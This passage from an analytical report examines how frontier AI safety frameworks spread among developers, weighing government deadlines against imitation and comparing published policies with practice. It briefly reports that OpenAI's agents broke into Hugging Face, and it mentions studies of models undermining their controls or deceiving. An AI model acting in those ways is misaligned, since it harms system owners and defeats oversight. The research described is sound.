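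Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues were less hesitant about the same list. They called it the government's "best practice" and scored six companies' policies against its 42 practices. Anthropic came first with 82%, partly because only it had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The researchers hoped the comparison would encourage a race to the top. But they scored only what companies had written, and they treated a provisional list as a standard without new evidence to support it.

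Critics had no results to point to either. Four days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI considered most of the government's requests fine but complained that they left out independent risk assessments. It found none of the companies' policies close to adequate. MIRI and the 15 researchers could therefore both support publishing such policies while disagreeing about how good the existing ones were.

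### The Seoul signatories and their deadline

At Seoul, officials moved from asking what companies did to setting out what a framework should contain. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, explain how they chose their thresholds, and say how outsiders take part in checking them. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

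The British government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes statements from 25 people, making it a good record of why people endorsed the companies' safety commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would also be needed. Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR had helped originate safety frameworks, was pleased that so many parties had agreed to set "red lines". None of the 25 mentioned a harm that a framework had prevented.

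Thirteen of the 25 spoke for companies or institutes that had just signed the commitments. Their praise is weak evidence of outside approval, and it did not reliably predict what they would do. Leaders of Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, welcomed the commitments, but none of these organisations produced a framework by the deadline.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. The British government was still adding signatories on 7 February, according to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, although xAI's was a draft and only nine set capability thresholds. Ten of the companies were among the original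 sixteen signatories, and Magic and Nvidia had joined later.

That left eight signatories. On its tracking page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR lists six that had published no framework: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu from the original group, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax from the later one. IBM had summarised its existing rules but had no framework addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025, ten months after the summit, METR still counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies.

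### The public, customers and insurers

Like officials, the public could endorse a practice. Before Bletchley, the British government published a survey of nine countries. In each country, most respondents wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. This is public support for outside review, but not for safety frameworks, which a company can write and apply by itself.

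Customers, investors and insurers are almost absent from this history. The Seoul text mentions none of them; its examples of outsiders who might help assess a company are governments, civil society, academics and the public. Anthropic addressed its customers when it published its policy, but only to reassure them. The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic left before either company had a framework, so their departure shows concern about safety but not approval of this practice.

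An insurer's approval would be especially informative, because an insurer that charged a company less for having a good framework would lose money if the framework did not work. A minister who praises a framework takes a much smaller risk. But even insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe for which they had no past claims.

### When approval comes before proof

Official endorsement replaced proof of success, at least for safety frameworks. Endorsers relied on what they expected the practice to achieve and on the word of the people who had designed it. They also could not confirm that companies were following their frameworks, because the texts were too vague for outsiders to verify, according to critics cited by Pistillo. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted during the summit that three of four developers had reportedly not given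 the British government the early access to models they had agreed to at Bletchley.

During the Green Revolution, Indian officials promoted new crops before most farmers had seen them succeed, but they also set up demonstration plots so farmers could check the advice against the harvest. A defender of the staged account could cite this as a precedent, but the nearest equivalent for AI companies is an evaluation that finds a flaw. Such a result shows that the test works, but it doesn't show that the company would keep its promise to stop.

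Official advice can also fail when people cannot see its results. Rogers describes a health worker in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas who spent two years trying to persuade 200 families to boil their drinking water, and eleven did. One housewife who found germ theory absurd asked how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person. Another, whom the village still treated as an outsider, boiled her water partly to win the health worker's approval.

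The villagers could ignore the health worker with few social consequences, and they risked more by defying local custom. AI companies, however, were dealing with governments that could regulate them. When the White House called voluntary promises a bridge to government action, it both praised the companies and reminded them that rules might follow. At Seoul, governments asked for frameworks and set a date. In the staged account, endorsement makes others want to copy a practice, but these endorsers asked for it directly, so a company that then adopted a framework may have been responding to pressure. Their approval came before most of the companies had frameworks, though whether the deadline explains when companies published is a separate question.

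Approval of this kind may also be less durable than visible success. Rogers concluded from studies of family planning that people who adopt a practice partly for a reward have less reason to continue it. A company that publishes a framework to please a government likewise has less reason to maintain it if the government loses interest. Before the Seoul deadline, President Trump revoked the executive order that the Biden administration had promised alongside the White House commitments.

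## Imitation: did developers copy one another?

By March 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and the documents resemble one another. According to the pioneer-and-imitation model, Anthropic went first and the other eleven imitated it. But officials at the Seoul summit had also asked for frameworks by February 2025, so some companies may have published theirs to meet that request rather than to imitate Anthropic.

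A developer that imitated Anthropic would have adopted no safety policy, or adopted one later, if Anthropic had never published its own. No one can observe what would have happened in 2023 without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of the dates, the wording of the documents and the reasons given by the people involved.

### Other ways to become alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They distinguished three mechanisms, which *Technohybridism* (2026) applies to the spread of machine-written language. Coercion comes from rules or from the demands of somebody the organisation depends on, such as a government or a large customer. Imitation is likely when organisations are unsure what to do, because copying an answer takes less effort than working one out. The third mechanism is professional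 norms, which people with the same training carry from one employer to the next.

Companies can also act alike without influencing one another. Max Weber's example was a crowd in the street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. If several developers' models became good at biology in the same year, each developer might add the same safeguard without looking at what the others did.

Any of four conditions could have produced safety frameworks. Governments requested them. Nobody knew how to manage the risks of models that did not exist yet, and such uncertainty encourages copying. The founders of Anthropic and the leaders of ARC Evals had worked at OpenAI and probably brought similar ideas to what they wrote. Models were also improving across the industry.

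The mechanisms can also combine. A company may write a framework because a minister has asked for one, which is coercion, and then base the text on a rival's because that is easier than starting from nothing. Imitation would then explain what the framework contains, but not why the company has one.

### The doctors and the new antibiotic

A study of doctors illustrates how easily researchers can mistake one mechanism for another. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four Illinois towns took up tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They used pharmacists' records rather than the doctors' memories to find each doctor's first prescription, and asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially. Doctors with many such ties adopted the drug earlier, and the number of adopters among them grew faster and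 faster at first, as if each new user were persuading others. Among isolated doctors, adoption was slower and steadier. Coleman and his colleagues concluded that the drug had spread by contagion, from one doctor to another.

Other researchers used the same data to test their own theories of social influence. In 1987 Ronald Burt argued that doctors had copied people in a similar social position, who were often their rivals, more than the people they talked to. If he was right, this would lend some support to the theory that competing firms copy one another.

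These studies had not properly allowed for the drug companies' marketing. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (2001) added figures on tetracycline advertising to the original data, the effect of contagion disappeared. The companies had been marketing the drug heavily in the same months that more doctors were adopting it, which made it look as though the doctors were persuading one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien also saw little reason to expect contagion, because tetracycline was much like antibiotics the doctors already knew, and they hardly needed a colleague's reassurance to try it.

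In 2011 Raghuram Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Thomas Valente studied a new drug for a serious chronic infection and found that doctors influenced one another, even after allowing for visits from salespeople. But a rising number of users is weak evidence of imitation until someone has accounted for outside influences such as advertising. For safety frameworks, the counterpart of advertising is the series of official requests that ran from the White House in July 2023 to the Seoul deadline.

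### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a formula that separates the two kinds of influence. In each period, the chance that a firm which has not yet adopted a practice will do so is

p + qF

where F is the share of firms that have already adopted it. The number p is a firm's chance of adopting when nobody else has. It covers every influence that does not depend on the number of users, such as advertising, a minister's letter or the firm's own test results. The number q measures how much the existing users add to that chance. If q is zero, the firms ignore one another.

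Suppose there are 20 firms, p is 5% a quarter and q is 40%. When five firms have adopted, F is 25%, so each of the other 15 has a 5% + (40% × 25%) = 15% chance of adopting in the next quarter. On average, 2.3 of them will adopt.

| Firms that have adopted | Chance for each remaining firm | Expected new adopters | Expected new adopters if q were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
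| 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 35% | 1.8 | 0.3 |

If firms imitate one another, each firm that hasn't adopted a practice becomes more likely to do so as others adopt it, but fewer such firms remain. New adoptions therefore peak near the middle and then decline, and a graph of total adoptions over time has the S shape that Rogers described. Without imitation, new adoptions fall from the start.

An S shape doesn't prove imitation, though. Suppose q is zero and p is 5% in most quarters but jumps to 50% in one quarter because of a deadline. The total would rise slowly, jump and then almost level off, which looks much like an S on a graph with only a few points. The chance that a firm which hasn't yet adopted will do so in a given quarter is more informative. If firms imitate one another, that chance should be highest late on, when most of their peers have adopted, whereas if they respond to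 a deadline, it should be highest just before the deadline.

### Twelve frameworks and one deadline

METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's policy to September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and Naver and Magic published theirs in the middle of that year. The other seven frameworks appeared in early 2025, in time for METR's March survey. The table shows these dates alongside the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments.

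| Period | New frameworks | F at the start | Firms without a framework at the start | Share of those that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | Anthropic | 0% | 20 | 5% |
| October–December 2023 | OpenAI | 5% | 19 | 5% |
| January–March 2024 | None | 10% | 18 | 0% |
| April–September 2024 (two quarters) | Google DeepMind, Naver, Magic | 10% | 18 | 17% |
| October–December 2024 | None | 25% | 15 | 0% |
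| January–March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft) | 25% | 15 | 47% |
| April–December 2025 (three quarters) | None | 60% | 8 | 0% |

The dates fit a deadline much better than they fit imitation. At the start of the last quarter of 2024, 5 of the 20 companies had frameworks, and none of the other 15 published one that quarter. Seven of them did in the next quarter, although F was still 25% when it began. With F unchanged, only a rise in p can explain the jump under the formula, and the obvious reason for that rise is the Paris summit on 10–11 February.

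Imitation should have been strongest after the summit, because 60% of the companies had adopted frameworks by then, but adoption stopped. Even if the others' example had given each of the eight holdouts only a 10% chance of adopting per quarter, the chance that none would adopt a framework in the rest of 2025 was about 8%. At the adoption rate of early 2025, that chance would have been far below one in a million.

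One fair objection to the calculation is that the formula treats the remaining firms as alike, while the eight holdouts were unusual and not much like Google. Inflection, for example, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit. But this objection doesn't explain the jump. Counting IBM and Samsung as adopters doesn't help the case for imitation either. METR already had both of their documents in March 2025, so they would make the cluster larger.

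The earlier dates are also close to official events. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI published about six weeks after Bletchley. Either company might have been following Anthropic, but neither published at a time when a rival's example was the only influence on it.

Twelve cases are too few to prove much. Only eleven of them could have imitated Anthropic, and seven of those moved within the same few weeks. Separating ordinary pressure, imitation and the effect of the deadline would mean estimating three numbers from about half a dozen distinct events. The choice of companies also affects the result. The 20 in the table had all promised to publish a framework, so they were bound to look responsive to the deadline, and most had promised nothing in 2023. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba would lower every value of F.

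Later publication dates are weak evidence that developers copied one another. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so a company that publishes its first one now may just be obeying the law. OpenAI has written a second framework, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets "emerging legal requirements".

Anthropic may have contributed to the deadline. British officials listed most of the features of ARC Evals' design soon after Anthropic adopted it, and the Seoul text asked for several of the same features. If Anthropic did contribute, it influenced other companies through governments. The order of events would then match Natarajan's version of the staged account, in which endorsement comes before imitation, but those companies would still have been responding to a request.

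### Shared structure and wording

The texts are better evidence of copying, because a deadline can explain why a company published something but not the details of what it wrote. In August 2024 METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found nine common elements. It looked for these elements in the nine newer frameworks in March 2025 and again in December.

| Element | Newer frameworks with it, March 2025 (of 9) | December 2025 (of 9) |
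|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 6 |
| Security for the model's weights | 8 | 8 |
| Safeguards on the model's use | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 5 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 4 | 4 |
| When and how often to test | 6 | 6 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 7 | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 9 | 9 |

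The resemblance is real, but METR's method makes it more likely to appear, because METR began with what the first three companies had in common. Nearly all of these elements were also in the Seoul commitments. An exception is the promise to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, which by December was the least common of the nine. We would expect this if the later companies had worked mainly from the Seoul text, but some may have left the promise out because it is one of the more demanding elements.

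Smaller details also suggest that developers read one another's frameworks. The Seoul text let companies choose which dangers to cover. Microsoft and Amazon both chose weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and models that speed up AI research itself, all of which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already covered. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is similar to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first framework did, but this is weaker evidence because computer security specialists have long used those grades.

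Cohere seems to have met the request in its own way. Its framework focuses on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and answers that lead to illegal discrimination. It also lacks capability thresholds, which were central to the earlier frameworks. If Cohere was imitating Anthropic, it copied little more than the idea of having a framework.

Between March and December 2025, some of the newer frameworks moved closer to the first three. METR found that xAI had added conditions for halting a release and Nvidia had added conditions for halting development. These companies may have been learning from their peers, but they may also have been responding to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, or to California's law, passed in September. Both describe what a framework should contain, so the cause is again hard to isolate.

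### Who gets the credit?

Anthropic has made the strongest claim for its own influence. In February 2026, it wrote that its policy "did encourage" other companies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. Anthropic also has a reason to overestimate its influence, because it had justified the policy partly by the hope of a race to the top. An admission from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be more convincing, since neither has much to gain by crediting a competitor.

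In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund agree that "many companies modeled their frameworks" on Anthropic's. Their judgement deserves some weight because they follow the industry closely and had no stake in the answer. But they don't name the companies or give their evidence, and they make the remark in passing while worrying that the same companies might follow Anthropic in weakening their promises.

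Others trace the frameworks to different origins. METR credits its own 2023 proposal with introducing the concept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies published frameworks "following the AI Seoul Summit", although three had published before it. These accounts are compatible if METR supplied the design, Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it, and governments got most of the others to do the same. If so, OpenAI is the most plausible imitator of Anthropic, because it was a direct rival and published soon after Anthropic did, before any government had set it a deadline.

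### Filters against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time. They include classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block any that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says that some other companies have since installed classifiers "in a similar vein", but it doesn't say that they copied the idea.

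There is good evidence of a common cause. OpenAI had already reported that an early version of deep research, its tool for writing long research reports, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR quoted that finding in March 2025, two months before Anthropic switched on ASL-3. In April, OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models described a monitor that blocked dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. So at least one rival, OpenAI, was using a similar safeguard before Anthropic did, and had reason to because of its own test results.

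That doesn't rule out all influence. Anthropic had published research on its classifiers early in 2025, and engineers at other companies could have borrowed its methods. But the decision to add a filter looks more like a crowd opening umbrellas when it rains. Each company saw from its own tests that the danger was close and responded in an obvious way.

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own. Williams and Freund like this clause because it supports a race to the top. The clause applies only if Anthropic can match the safeguard at a comparable cost, so Anthropic could decline to copy one that would cost it much more than it cost the rival. It also covers only safeguards that a rival already uses, so another developer has to adopt a safeguard before Anthropic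 is committed to matching it.

### Risk reports and safety cases

The same policy introduced regular risk reports, an area where Anthropic was clearly ahead. It promised one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. Unlike a system card, each report must also explain why the company decided to proceed.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a forerunner of the risk reports that rivals could see. In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in this structured way. They hoped that others would start, but noted that California's law and the European code call for much of the same information. If OpenAI or Google began to publish risk reports next year, it would again be unclear whether they were copying Anthropic or complying with the law.

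OpenAI took up a related practice in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. OpenAI wants structured documents of this kind before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

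A safety case is similar to a risk report, since both require a company to argue that the danger is acceptable. But OpenAI says its models for the practice are aviation and nuclear power. Researchers had also been recommending safety cases to AI companies for two years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to produce safety cases and share them. Adopting ideas from specialists in other fields is closer to following professional norms, as DiMaggio and Powell describe them, than to copying a rival.

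Anthropic had once planned something similar. Its earlier policy said that once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026. OpenAI published its guidelines seven months later, so if it was imitating Anthropic, it was following a policy that Anthropic had already abandoned.

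### Evaluators inside the company

The clearest case of one company following another came in September 2026. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei called on every frontier developer to do the same, but committed Anthropic without waiting for them.

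OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a pledge similar to Amodei's the same day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Few explanations other than imitation would account for a matching promise within hours, and no government had set a date for one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman promising "employee-like access", which is close to what Amodei had offered. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also backed Amodei's plan, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

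But both companies were under the same pressure. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, models that act on their own, had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan reports that alarm was growing in Washington and that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in the week of Amodei's essay, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Both chief executives therefore had reason to offer something, but Amodei's essay probably determined what Altman offered, because Altman could hardly have promised less on the same day without looking worse.

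The companies' next steps are harder to attribute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish. At the end of the month, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced the company's first team, mentioned both its own pledge and the accord. OpenAI announced its programme in November as a way of honouring the accord and, Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

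| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 12 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 |
| First embedded assessments announced | 18 September (Accenture), 15 October (METR) | 16 November |
| Assessors | METR, Accenture and SecureBio | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Form | Six METR staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Separate projects, each on a set topic |

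The two programmes differ more than the pledges did. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation studies its own subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Critics think these assessments fall well short of Altman's promise.

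Neither company had an established design to copy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI told NPR much the same two months later. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies to imitate each other when standards are lacking, but the two may also become alike because METR works in both and can ask each for what the other provides.

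Who was first is also debatable. METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack before either pledge, and IT之家 reports that METR read thousands of logs and used laptops the company supplied. Anthropic was the first of the two to make a general promise of permanent access, but it took the model from banking. It compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners have permanent desks inside large banks.

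### Do Chinese developers follow?

Jacobs and colleagues held that people copy those they regard as peers. Chinese developers are a good test of this claim because they build competing models and can read everything American companies publish, but may not regard those companies as peers.

No Chinese company had a framework on METR's list, not even the three that had signed the Seoul commitments. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments to a Chinese body in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, partly by attacking them as a hostile user might. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, with an added call for closer attention to the misuse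 of AI in "frontier fields".

The Chinese companies had a good reason to sign besides imitation, because the organiser, the China AI Industry Alliance, has state backing. They already had to register public chatbots with regulators and pass a safety assessment before launch. They had much less reason to worry about a deadline set in Seoul. The fact that they joined one another and ignored the foreign companies therefore supports the theory less than it first appears to.

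Nationality doesn't predict very well which of the other signatories published a framework, either. Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States didn't publish one, while Naver in South Korea did. In Abu Dhabi, G42 published a framework but the Technology Innovation Institute didn't. G42 had taken a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and dependence on an American partner may have mattered more to it than any feeling of kinship.

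Chinese researchers have borrowed from abroad more openly. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework with the same basic design as the American ones. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable danger. It covers biological threats, hacking and loss of control, and for biology it recommends two tests developed elsewhere, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Zhang and colleagues say the framework was meant as an example for other developers. They also describe governments as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about the dangers, so even this resemblance may partly be a common response to the same technology.

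If the theory is right, a Chinese example should persuade Chinese companies better than an American one. But at Ramapuram, farmers ignored eight wells on an institute's land and followed only once a small farmer had one. The Shanghai laboratory is also an institute, and it doesn't have to compete with Alibaba to sell its models, so DeepSeek would be a more persuasive example. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to replicate themselves, but it has not published the results, so its rivals have little to imitate.

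## Adoption on paper and in practice

A count of published safety frameworks doesn't show whether a company stops work when a test goes badly or files the document and carries on as before. This problem didn't arise at Ramapuram, because a farmer had to dig a well to get water from it. A company that only pretends to follow a safety framework may still get most of what it wanted, since outsiders can read the document but seldom see what the company does.

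### Decoupling and late adopters

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why organisations have so many rules they don't follow. Organisations depend on the approval of governments, funders and the public, and they win it partly by having the plans and procedures people expect. If those procedures don't suit the work, managers keep them in name but let staff work largely as before, which is called decoupling, and they avoid inspections that would expose the gap.

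Six years later Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker added a claim about timing. They studied how American cities adopted civil service reform, the hiring of officials by examination instead of political favour, between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted it quickly where their state required it and slowly elsewhere. In the early years a city's circumstances, such as its size and share of immigrants, helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, but later they did not. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters had problems the reform could solve, while later ones adopted it because respectable cities were by then expected to have it.

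They recorded which cities adopted the reform, but not whether those cities stopped giving jobs to friends. Predicting that late adopters comply less requires the added assumption that an organisation seeking approval will do only as much as approval requires. A study of more than 2,700 American hospitals by James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) gives this some support. Early adopters of quality-management programmes tailored them to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters copied the standard form and gained mainly in legitimacy.

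Anthropic and OpenAI would be expected to act on their frameworks more than the companies that published theirs just before the Seoul deadline. The staged account gives no reason to expect this difference, because in that account, imitators want the results the pioneer got.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues measured how much companies promise in the twelve frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing decisions about them. One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may"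 scores lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

| First framework | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| Middle of 2024 | Magic 11%, Naver 10% | 10.5% |
| Early 2025 | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, Nvidia 16%, xAI 16%, Cohere 8% | 17% |

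Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish, score well above the rest, but the prediction fails among the others. Magic and Naver score lower than six of the seven companies that published after them. G42's high score should be read with caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. The earliest companies also had more time to improve their texts. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example.

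Late adopters may also have less dangerous models, for which a modest framework may be enough. Stelling and colleagues count five companies as leaders in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These five average 25% and the other seven average 15%, so being at the frontier may matter as much as adopting early. Comparing only the five reduces this problem. The three that published first average 29%, while Meta and xAI average 18.5%. The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind, and five companies is a very small sample. The objection is also partly consistent with the theory, since Tolbert and Zucker's late adopters were cities with no special need for the reform.

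But a low score isn't evidence of decoupling, because a company can easily follow a framework that promises little. Meyer and Rowan would expect a company that only wanted approval to write an impressive document and ignore it. A company could have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%, by copying the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks, but none did. Perhaps the later companies expected somebody to hold them to what they wrote. Or perhaps the governments at Seoul cared more about whether a company had a framework than about what the framework contained.

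Some strong passages come from companies outside the leading five. Naver scores 90% for its timetable of tests, and G42 scores 90% for promising annual outside audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out. If so, that would be decoupling, but checking whether Naver keeps to its timetable would require information from inside the company.

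### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring conduct. They split the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what each item described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

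| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

This decline is consistent with the theory, but the study can't separate the effect of signing early from that of being a large frontier developer or belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on how to meet such commitments. The forum's six members all signed in the first group and scored 74.4% on average. Inflection, the only other company in that group, scored 36.7%, below the September average. The later companies may not have chosen to sign late, since the White House had worked out the text with the first seven. Some of the promises also didn't suit every signatory, since a company that mostly doesn't develop models has few weights to protect.

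Whether companies keep a promise seems to depend at least as much on how burdensome it is as on when they made it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. All nine companies that signed after July 2023 scored zero on the security of model weights, but so did Inflection and Meta from the first group.

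A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how, and some secrecy makes the weights safer. Every study that relies on documents has this problem. A company that has good safety practices but publishes little scores badly, while one with a large policy staff can score well whatever its engineers do. Since the earliest adopters also publish the most, such studies probably exaggerate the difference between them and later adopters.

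### Three rounds of the transparency index

Repeated scores show whether early leaders keep their lead. In October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rated ten companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclosed, from the data behind a model to its effects on society. The index covers far more than safety, but it is the longest series of scores for model documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round and compares it with the earlier two.

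| Round | Companies | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports about themselves, and much of the improvement came from information that companies first published in those reports. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. But part of the fall reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

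Of the six companies in all three rounds, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. IBM had the record score of 95, although it has no framework for severe risks. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers' demands may explain openness better than how early a company adopted the practice.

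Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. If that is right, early adopters care about appearances too, which makes it harder to separate companies that adopted a practice because they needed it from those that adopted it for approval.

### Grades for the text and for the testing

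The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded safety frameworks separately from risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies ran on their current models. Readers can therefore compare a company's written framework with its testing.

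| Company | First framework | Grade for framework | Grade for risk assessment | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2023 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 2025 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 2025 | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | F | F | F |
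| Mistral | None | F | F | F |

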